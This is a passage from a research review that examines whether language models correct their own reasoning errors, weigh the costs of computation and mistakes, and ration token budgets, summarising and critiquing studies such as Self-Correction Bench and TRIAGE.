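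*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), however, found that continuing a trace rarely lost a right answer in tests on mathematics with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It attributes the falling accuracy in earlier studies largely to differences in which traces were still running at each length. That explanation doesn't obviously apply to traces that experimenters kept running by adding "Wait", although the word itself may have prompted some changes in the answers.

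Deciding whether to continue also takes computation. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) compares answering immediately with continuing from the same text, and counts the computation each policy needs to produce the signals it uses to decide. If a model must write a long critique to estimate p, c should include the computation used to write it.

### Ignoring costs

A cost-blind model acts as if λ and η were zero. The inequality then becomes (1 − p)r > 0, which holds whenever the answer might be wrong and the model has some chance of correcting it. The model would therefore revise too often and reason for too long.

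Training could produce this behaviour by rewarding right answers without penalising length. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that adds such a penalty. According to Oh and Gobet's summary in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), the reward is the amount by which a piece of reasoning increases the log probability of the right answer, minus a fixed penalty per token.

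Indifference to being wrong could have the opposite effect and make a model check too little. If a model's behaviour gives almost no weight to whether the final answer is right, it also gives almost no weight to recoveries and harmful flips, and even a tiny penalty on computation is enough to make it stop. Too little checking is therefore compatible with a failure of cost perception. An experiment has to vary the penalties for computation and for mistakes separately to tell which one the model ignores.

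### Stopping without using the comparison

A model could estimate p well and respond to prices, yet still stop at the wrong time. It might end its trace when the text resembles a typical ending, or check every answer once, however likely the answer is to be right.

Suppose that nine answers in ten have a 95% chance of being right and the tenth has a 50% chance. At the rates from the worked example, revising every answer lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points, while revising only the uncertain ones raises it by about 1.5 points. A model that has the information to tell these answers apart but treats them all alike loses that difference in accuracy.

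A good stopping rule needs more than confidence, because a model should stop either when its answer is very likely right or when it has little chance of improving it. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each case. One ends reasoning when the model is confident, at the risk of submitting a wrong answer, and the other ends it when the problem looks unsolvable, at the risk of giving up too soon. With only the confidence threshold, the model would keep working on problems it can't solve.

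### Overestimating the chance of being right

Confabulation would lead to the wrong decision even if the model compared costs and benefits correctly, because rereading a plausible justification would make its estimate of p too high. If the model could have written an equally plausible justification for a wrong answer, the justification is no evidence that this answer is right. In the worked example, the model would stop once its estimate of p passed 0.9, even if the true value were lower.

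*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes something similar when models decide whether to refuse a request. The decision was often evident from a model's internal state before it wrote its reasoning. Letting the models reason left 70% to 97% of decisions unchanged. An early decision is not necessarily a mistake, because some requests are clear enough to decide at once. These experiments also did not test self-correction.

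Overconfidence alone isn't evidence of confabulation either, since a model can be badly calibrated for reasons unrelated to its explanations. The evidence has to show that the model's justification doesn't reflect what produced the answer, and that giving the justification makes the model more confident or keeps it from correcting the answer.

### When better decisions would not help

The main rival explanation is that r is too low. A better policy can prevent harmful flips and save computation, but it can't fix errors that the revision procedure doesn't fix. It can add at most (1 − A)r to accuracy. For DeepSeek-Chat, which had few errors to repair in Li's tests, that limit is one percentage point.

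Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't mean being able to repair it. Li found that GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its wrong answers but corrected only 26.8%. When Li gave it hints based on its own attempts to locate the errors, it corrected just 15.5%, perhaps because the hints pointed to the wrong steps. (The flag rate is hard to interpret alone, since a model that called every answer wrong would flag all its errors.)

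In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, flagged 200 arithmetic steps, of which 178 were wrong. Prompting the model again corrected at most 11.8% of those errors, or about 21, and most prompts left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Revising the flagged steps was worthwhile if the extra computation mattered little, but about 157 errors remained, and a better stopping rule would not have fixed them with the same single prompt.

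Oh and Gobet suggest that recovery might be rare because of a "prefix dominance trap", in which a model commits to a poor approach early and seldom escapes it. They propose that the model assess the problem before it starts to answer, but they offer no experiments of their own. If they are right, better decisions after the first answer would come too late to correct many errors.

Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't detect its errors. If its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, no stopping rule based on that confidence can separate them. Unlike confabulation, this explanation doesn't require the model to overestimate its accuracy.

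### Predictions that separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter changes the conditions or measures what the model could have known.

| Explanation | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost blindness | Changing the stakes or the token budget makes little difference | The model revises more or less as either price changes |
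| Poor stopping rule | Available signals predict whether another pass would help, but the model does not act on them | The model already stops and continues in line with those signals |
| Confabulation | The model keeps wrong answers with rising confidence, and removing its justification leads to more repairs | Confidence and repairs do not depend on the justification |
| Low recovery rate | Most errors remain even when the model knows which answers are wrong | The model repairs most errors once it knows about them |

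Cost blindness and poor stopping are hard to separate in practice. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a single failure, in which a model continues after the expected benefit has fallen below the cost or stops while further work is still worthwhile. But a model can be sensitive to cost and still stop at the wrong time. For example, if it shortens all its traces when tokens become expensive, it may cut off those that were about to succeed.

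In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) found that reasoning models tended to write longer traces for visual puzzles that took people longer, so trace length reflected difficulty. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people spent longer on the ones that succeeded, while the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. This pattern fits either explanation, since the models may have given too little weight to the tokens they used, or they may have failed to act on signs that the attempt was going badly. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the data can't show whether a given model's longer attempts at a puzzle fail more often than its shorter ones.

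Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose p is really 0.5, but the model estimates it at 0.95 and gives harmful flips no weight. It will revise, which is the right decision. Correcting only the weight on harmful flips would make it stop instead of revising.

The three causes come from largely separate literatures on the value of computation, efficient reasoning and unfaithful explanations, and no known study tests all three together. A joint test would need to vary the stakes and the token price, record signals of correctness, and remove the model's justifications from some of the text it rereads. It would also need to measure recovery and harm rates on the same questions to show how much better decisions could have improved the results.

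## Whether models notice their own errors

Misperceived cost, poor stopping criteria and confabulation can explain a model's failure to correct an error only if the model could have corrected it. Testing this requires measuring how often models fail to use knowledge they have and how often they lack it.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for unused knowledge by placing the same error in either the model's own turn or the user's message. In Tsui's example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. When Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's turn, as if the model had produced it, and let the model continue, it ended its turn without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model pointed out the mistake in its reply.

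The gap between the two conditions is the self-correction blind spot:

B = 1 − a_own / a_user

Here a_own is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in its own turn, and a_user is the same share when the error is in the user's turn. If a_user is zero, Tsui sets B to zero. Otherwise, B is 1 if the model corrects some of the user's errors and none of its own, and 0 if the position of the error makes no difference.

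Tsui tested fourteen open-weight models, none of them running as a reasoning model, on three sets of questions at temperature zero. The first set has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 GSM8K problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes made by language models. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent.

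| Questions | Error in user's turn | Error in own turn | Error in own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The GSM8K averages give a B of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. Averaged over all the models and question sets, B is 64.5%. Tsui found smaller blind spots in two commercial models, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

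These models clearly knew enough to answer most of the questions, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that they failed to notice the errors, because the two conditions differ in more than whose error it is. When the error is in the user's turn, the model has to write a reply, and it can solve the problem from scratch without checking the planted answer. When the error is in its own turn, the model can naturally stop after "The answer is 3". Tsui acknowledges that this design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a case of the model stopping too early rather than a separate cause of failed self-correction.

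### Why "Wait" helps

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy across the three sets from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% scored by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word. "Wait" makes it harder for the model to end its turn, and in ordinary text a correction often follows the word, so the result is consistent both with models failing to continue and with models failing to notice the error.

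However, every planted answer in the benchmark was wrong, so a model that reversed whatever answer it had just read would score well, especially on the 142 trivial questions asking which of two numbers is larger or smaller. Tsui did not measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. In the earlier experiment on long traces, which also used "Wait" to keep models going, the models eventually changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

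Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for fine-tuning ordinary chat models, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on"). In two large datasets of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 markers. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such traces, over 98% of which were not about mathematics, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%.

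Some of that reduction comes from a lower score in the comparison condition, where the error is in the user's turn. On GSM8K, fine-tuning raised the share of errors the model corrected in its own turn from 1.9% to 36.3%, but lowered its accuracy in the comparison condition from 65.2% to 55.6%. Against the original 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would be 44% instead of the reported 35%. The improvement is still large, and it is good evidence that training on corrections makes a model more likely to attempt them.

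Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the models' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each token. Tsui took the activity at the last token of the error and averaged the difference between having the error in the model's own turn and having it in the user's turn. The result is a direction, which Tsui subtracted from Llama 3.1 8B's activity while the error was in its own turn. At a moderate strength, this raised the correction rate on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same procedure raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 19.0% to 31.4%. Both rates are still well below those the models reached with the error in the user's turn.

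At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as though it were starting a reply to someone else. This suggests that the direction carries information about conversation turns, and perhaps none about errors. "Wait" barely moved the models' activity along the direction, so it must work in some other way.

A mathematical theory of the blind spot describes how an error's influence passes from token to token through the model's attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. According to the theory, a blind spot arises exactly when the spectral radius of this process is at least one, roughly meaning that the influence does not die out as the text continues. Its predictions matched measured blind-spot rates with a typical error of 3.2%. It also reproduces the 89.3% reduction from "Wait", but Tsui had already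 published that figure, so matching it is a weaker test than predicting a new result.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A model may correct planted errors more easily than its own. Tsui tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using errors that they had made and left uncorrected. This selection makes a_own zero by construction, so the blind-spot formula is not useful here. Tsui instead put each error in the user's turn. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the collection of errors.

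With the error in the user's turn, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 89.5% of the altered GSM8K problems, but it did so on only 6.4% of the mathematics problems it had got wrong by itself. Some of the problems in the second group came from olympiads. Without the two hardest sources, the second figure rises to 12.5%, but only 64 problems remain, so the margin of error is wide.

This is probably a selection effect, because natural errors occur in problems that the model has just failed to solve, whereas planted errors occur in problems that it could often have solved. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that may be too high, because Tsui did not compare it with fresh attempts at the same problems, which would also have solved some of them. The blind spot is real in these small models, but it may explain only about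 a tenth of their natural errors or less. No similar test exists for the larger models in the benchmark.

Silver and colleagues report more optimistic results. They let each model write about 100 tokens of a solution, had Llama 3.1 405B introduce an error, and compared the model's final accuracy with its accuracy on unaltered solutions.

| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, error planted | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, error planted |
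|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 recovered nearly all of its accuracy, the two large non-reasoning models recovered a good part of theirs, and the three smallest models recovered little. This agrees with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, and it shows that non-reasoning models often correct errors in their own turn when they still have most of the solution to write. But these errors were also planted, and some, like the altered overtime rate, directly contradicted the problem statement.

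QwQ's result also depended on who had written the opening. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when another model had written the opening that contained the planted error. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often did not start its usual self-questioning after text in an unfamiliar style. A model that noticed errors by checking the arithmetic would not be so sensitive to style.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

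Li measured detection and repair separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model first judged whether its wrong solutions were correct. It also tried to repair them without a hint, with a hint from its own attempt to locate the error, and finally over up to three rounds. The table gives each rate in percent with its 95% interval.

| Model | Errors | Flagged as wrong | Repaired | Repaired with hint | Repaired in up to three rounds |
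|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7 (37–75) | 16.7 (6–35) | 26.7 (12–46) | 20.0 (8–39) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5 (75–87) | 26.8 (20–34) | 15.5 (10–22) | 67.9 (60–75) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1 (6–16) | 29.1 (22–37) | 12.8 (8–19) | 60.8 (53–69) |

GPT-3.5 flagged a share of its errors eight times as large as Claude 3 Haiku did, but the two models repaired about the same share. Detection as Li measured it therefore predicted repair poorly. Li also writes that hints hurt every model, but in the table DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without. With only 30 errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. Li tested only wrong answers, so these figures don't measure how often a model would flag a right answer or change it to a wrong one.

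Li proposes an "error depth hypothesis" to explain why the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. Under this hypothesis, stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem or planning the solution badly, which rereading seldom fixes. In support, Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The models classified their own errors, which assumes they have the ability being tested. DeepSeek's figures of 44%, 33% and 22% can't be shares of all 30 errors. They match four, three and two errors out of nine, so the classification may cover only a few cases. All three models are also several generations old.

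A very different experiment more cleanly separates noticing an error from repairing it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to push models off topic, adding a direction for an unrelated concept to their internal activity as the models wrote. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability while the steering was still active.

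Such restarts were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and the new attempt was better about half the time, so 3.8% of all responses improved. In four smaller models, fewer than 1% of responses improved. These figures include only restarts that the model put into words, so they leave out any silent return to the topic.

They then copied the off-topic openings into a new response by the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded. The off-topic text alone was evidently enough to trigger a restart, without any special awareness of the interference. Steering made restarts rarer and much less successful.

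Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart to 31.7%, but each restart was about as likely to help as before. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also increased the number of attempts but not their success rate. This is less encouraging than Tsui's result with the same model, perhaps because the steering continued while the model was trying to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues tried only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training.

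### When someone else finds the fault

If noticing errors were the main difficulty, models should do well when someone else finds the error. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested this on an open-ended task with strict rules. Eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7, were asked to produce trick questions like those of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have an intuitive wrong answer and a single right one. The questions could not be copies of published test items. Three language models acted as judges and rejected any question that broke a rule. After a rejection, the original model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again.

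On average, 23.0% of the questions were valid at first and 44.1% after the second attempt. Only rejected questions went back for revision, so the total could not fall. If the models had replaced the rejected questions with new ones that each had the same 23.0% chance of being valid, the total would have reached about 41%, so the increase is weak evidence of successful reflection.

When the models had to invent questions, validity rose from 17.2% to 28.1%, slightly less than the 31% that redrawing would give. When they could search their memory for existing trick questions from outside the test, validity rose from 28.9% to 60.2%, well above the 49% from redrawing. So the criticism helped when the models had suitable material to choose from.

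Among the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% broke the same rule as before. Much of this repetition would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of violation made up most of the failures. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that the rate would have been 74.7% if the second failures had been random draws from the same mix. Even though the models knew the fault, they repeated it about 11 points more often than that, a statistically significant difference.

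o4-mini reasoned that a riddle about lily pads was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's best-known items. After the judges rejected the riddle, o4-mini defended it and submitted it again. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others. This comparison deserves little weight, because the gains listed for it average about 6 points, which doesn't fit the overall gain of 21. The judges also agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

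### People and models under one protocol

Tao and colleagues compared models with people by giving both the same questions and instructions. The people were crowdworkers in India, about 10 to 15 per task, with a target of five answers per question. Each person or model answered once, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it.

The first of the three tasks was to read each of 908 film reviews and estimate the score out of ten that its writer had given. The second, MalAlgoQA, was to pick which of four lines of reasoning leads to a given answer, right or wrong, to a mathematics question. The third, TISER, was to answer questions about the order of events in a text. The table shows the mean squared error for the film scores, where lower is better, and the percentage of right answers for the other two tasks.

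| Who answered | Film scores (error) | MalAlgoQA | TISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

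People improved on all three tasks. Every model got worse at the film scores, and the models barely changed on the other two tasks. Two newer models were tested only on MalAlgoQA and also changed little. Over five runs, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

People and models also revised one another's answers in the study. People improved the answers, or at least made them no worse, in nearly every combination, even when revising film scores from models that had initially been more accurate than they were. Models tended to move answers towards what they would have said themselves, which helped when the first answer came from a weaker source and hurt otherwise. On MalAlgoQA, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved answers from most sources.

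The instructions described the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when the model had written it, and asked the model to agree or disagree. In Tsui's terms, this puts the model's natural errors in the user's turn. The models should have improved if the blind spot had been the main obstacle. The wording may also have encouraged disagreement. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change a film score only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less often and lost less accuracy, but still lost some.

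The human result also has weaknesses. The second-round statistics on agreement between people combine those who revised their own answers with those who revised someone else's. If the accuracy figures do the same, part of the human gain came from a second opinion, which is new information.

### Whether rereading can add information

Tao and colleagues conclude that a model's revision is "conditioned re-generation", meaning that the model produces another answer of the usual kind instead of correcting the first one. They base this partly on the argument that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer. As described earlier, this argument doesn't account for the extra computation in a second pass, which can let the model work out what the question already implies.

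The large gains on SAT are the clearest counterexample. The gains people made in Tao and colleagues' own experiment are another, provided they didn't come from second opinions.

The argument is stronger for the film scores, because a review doesn't fully determine the score its writer gave. Some uncertainty would remain however long a model thought. But the argument implies only that revision must eventually stop helping. It doesn't explain why all five models got worse. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models drifted towards their typical answers, but acknowledge that other explanations, such as anchoring on the earlier text, would also fit.

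Tao and colleagues' measurements don't provide separate support for the argument. They run a model ten times and estimate its uncertainty as −log₂ of the share of right answers. If eight runs out of ten are right before revision and six after it, uncertainty rises from 0.32 to 0.74 bits, for an "information gain" of −0.42. This only restates a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, as they say themselves. They formally define the gain as mutual information, which can never be negative, so the negative values they report can't be mutual information.

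The remaining empirical claim, that revising does no better than answering again, mostly holds on these tasks. Over ten runs, no model did significantly better by revising on the film scores or MalAlgoQA. According to the study's text, the same was true of TISER, but in the detailed results Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% after revising and 53.0% after answering again. The difference is small but remains significant after correction for the study's 15 comparisons. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised their MalAlgoQA answers up to five times, almost all of any gain came from the first revision.

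### Noticing without improving

On MalAlgoQA, the models showed signs of noticing their errors. They changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On the film scores, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. This ratio is better evidence of error detection than Li's flag rates because it accounts for how often the models changed right answers.

Even a clear signal of this kind may not raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, then changes 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. It is six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Changing right answers lowers its accuracy by 4 percentage points. If it replaces wrong answers at random from the other three options, it gains back only 2 points. To break even, it would need to pick the correct option for two thirds of the wrong answers it changes.

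Tao and colleagues tested whether models can repair errors once they are told about them. An oracle told each model whether its answer was right, but did not reveal the correct answer. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers. When told that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Guessing among the remaining options would repair 33.3%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B repaired only about 17%, so they must often have repeated the rejected answer or favoured another wrong answer over the right one.

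The oracle raised accuracy over ordinary revision by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Knowing better when to revise would therefore have made every model more accurate on this test. But even with the oracle, each model failed to correct more than half of its errors.

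## Whether models weigh the cost of thinking and of mistakes

Deciding whether to make another pass means weighing the computation it would use against the harm a wrong final answer would do. A prompt can specify either one, for example with a token budget or a points deduction for wrong answers. Developers can also build them into training, with a reward that falls as responses get longer or one that penalises wrong answers more than abstaining.

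### What a reward for correctness leaves out

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. This reward accounts for harmful revisions, because changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 1, just as correcting a wrong answer gains 1. But it doesn't penalize computation. If 10,000 more tokens raise the chance of being right from 90% to 90.1%, the expected reward rises by 0.001, so the reward favors writing them. With a penalty of 0.001 per thousand tokens, the same reasoning would lower the expected reward by 0.009.

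Training only on correctness also treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that on tests scored this way, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. Such training therefore gives a model no reason to abstain, even when its answer is almost certainly wrong and someone might act on it.

### Stated penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that sets the penalty for a mistake through a threshold, t, given in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, so a wrong answer loses three times what a right one gains at t = 0.75, and nine times as much at t = 0.9.

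Moon tested this rule on 12 versions of small open models, taken from successive stages of training in four model families. When the prompt included a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the penalty, lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with that line in place and by 5.5 points without it.

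The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To check this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the average was 0.037. A model that responded gradually could score as low as 0.22 and still be using the threshold correctly. The models only had to compare two numbers in the prompt, so the result can't be explained by their not knowing their own accuracy. They may still have failed to understand an unfamiliar rule.

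Larger models do better, according to studies that Moon summarises. Four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by always abstaining. In another test, frontier models refused more questions as the penalty grew, and they chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty changed, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. That description does not fit every frontier model, but none of these results shows a model adjusting by the right amount.

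Some of the models gave useful confidence estimates but did not act on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, scores improved when the experimenters applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards. Moon found that this kind of repair can be fragile. A threshold calibrated on one set of factual questions and applied to another did worse at t = 0.75 than just adding the "I abstain" line.

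Training can make a model more cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a chosen penalty for a wrong answer. Models trained with different penalties took different levels of risk on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. But separate models, each trained on one penalty, did better than a single model trained to handle changing penalties. Moon found a similar problem with OLMo 3 7B, which did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training. It seems easier to train a model for a fixed penalty than to train it to adjust when the penalty changes.

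These experiments measured whether models answered or abstained. Models could also respond to higher stakes by checking their answers for longer or requiring stronger evidence before changing them, but abstention rates don't measure either response.

### One token budget for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, studied the cost of computation by making several questions share one token budget. They set exams of 5, 10 or 20 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics, leaving out the hardest ones. The prompt gave the questions, their point values, the total budget of reasoning tokens and the goal of maximising the score. The model then wrote one reasoning trace, in which it could take the questions in any order, skip some or return to earlier ones. It gave its final answers in a separate turn that did not count towards the budget.

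Fan and colleagues gave the exams to seven reasoning models. Five were open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 family and a family distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. For each exam length, the researchers drew 50 sets of questions and reused them with different orders and point values. They estimated the effort spent on each question by splitting the reasoning trace wherever the model wrote a question's label, such as Q3, and counting the tokens in each part.

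The table shows average correlations, where 0 means no relationship. The first three rows come from exams with equal points for every question and a random order. The last two come from exams with random point values between 1 and 15.

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Solving order and position in the exam | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
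| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Solving order and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Across all exam lengths, models put less effort into later questions (average correlation −0.34) and tended to solve questions in the order presented (+0.68). The first result largely follows from the second, because a model that works in order and runs out of tokens has none left for the last questions. The five open-weight models made a substantial attempt at 80% of the questions on the shortest exams and 40% on the longest, where they used no tokens on about half of the questions.

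The results for point values are the best evidence that the models ignored what their effort was worth, because the points were printed next to each question and using them required no self-knowledge. But the models may instead have overestimated how much of the exam they could finish within the budget. A model that expected to finish all of it would have no reason to start with the questions worth the most points.

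Models put more effort into harder questions, but this doesn't show that they planned, because a model that worked on each problem until it had an answer would also spend longer on the hard ones. Fan and colleagues call this a reactive response to difficulty. A model that planned ahead would also use difficulty to decide which questions to start with, but the correlation between difficulty and solving order was −0.03 on the shortest exams and only +0.18 on the longest. They also note that the link between effort and difficulty weakened as exams got longer. This is less conclusive, because a question that the model never reaches gets no tokens however hard it is.

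Fan and colleagues had each model try every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to find out which questions were worth attempting. They ranked the questions by points per token, giving zero to any that the model got wrong. On ten-question exams with random point values, presented from easiest to hardest, the questions the models attempted had a 59% overlap with an equal number of best-value questions, exactly what chance would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve with the larger budget.

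On five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher out of 100 than when each question had its own prompt and an equal share of the budget. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower than with separate prompts, by an average of 5.0 points. Separate prompts also prevent questions from interfering with each other, so poor rationing may not explain the whole loss. A more direct test put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 and 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. The smaller models' scores dropped little or not at all.

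### Planning prompts

Fan and colleagues then told the models that questions might differ in difficulty and that they should plan how to spend their tokens. On 20-question exams, the open-weight models attempted 54% of the questions instead of 40%. They still solved questions largely in the order given (0.60, compared with 0.64 before), and the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Planning made the models spread their effort more evenly, but they did not direct it towards the questions worth the most. DeepSeek-V4 Pro attempted slightly fewer questions than before and followed the given order more closely.

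A hint that the models could skip questions raised the share attempted to 45%. Another hint, to recheck early answers if there were tokens to spare, lowered the share slightly, to 37%. This condition is the closest to self-correction, but the share of questions attempted does not measure whether rechecking fixed or spoiled any answers.

Four of the models behaved the same way in a second domain, predicting the output of short Python functions. They followed the order of presentation almost perfectly (0.99), and their effort was again unrelated to the points (0.02).

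### Forecasting success and cost

In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested whether a model can forecast how many tokens a problem will take. They first had each model attempt about 30 problems separately and recorded which it got right and how many tokens it used. They then showed the model all the problems together, with a budget of half the total tokens it had used. Before solving anything, the model had to choose which problems to attempt, put them in order and assign tokens to each. They scored the plan using the recorded attempts, so the model never carried it out.

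The measure of success is triage efficiency:

(V − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random)

Here V is the number of correct answers the plan would produce, V_random is the average for attempting the problems in random order, and V_oracle is the best possible number given the recorded results. A score of 1 matches the oracle and a score of 0 matches random order.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored every plan in two ways. Under advisory scoring, each problem used as many tokens as it had in the recorded attempt, whatever the plan assigned. Under enforced scoring, a problem earned nothing if the plan assigned it fewer tokens than it had needed, and the assigned tokens still counted as used. Suppose three solvable problems need 1,000, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the model assigns them 900, 900 and 3,200. The model gets three right answers under advisory scoring but only one under enforced scoring, using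 5,000 tokens in both cases.

The 20 models, ten of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, were given problems from mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. Their average efficiency was 0.10 under advisory scoring and −0.60 under enforced scoring. The models therefore chose and ordered problems only slightly better than chance, and their token forecasts were much worse. Giving each selected problem an equal share of the tokens would have closed 57% of the gap between the two scores, and giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20% would have closed 89%.

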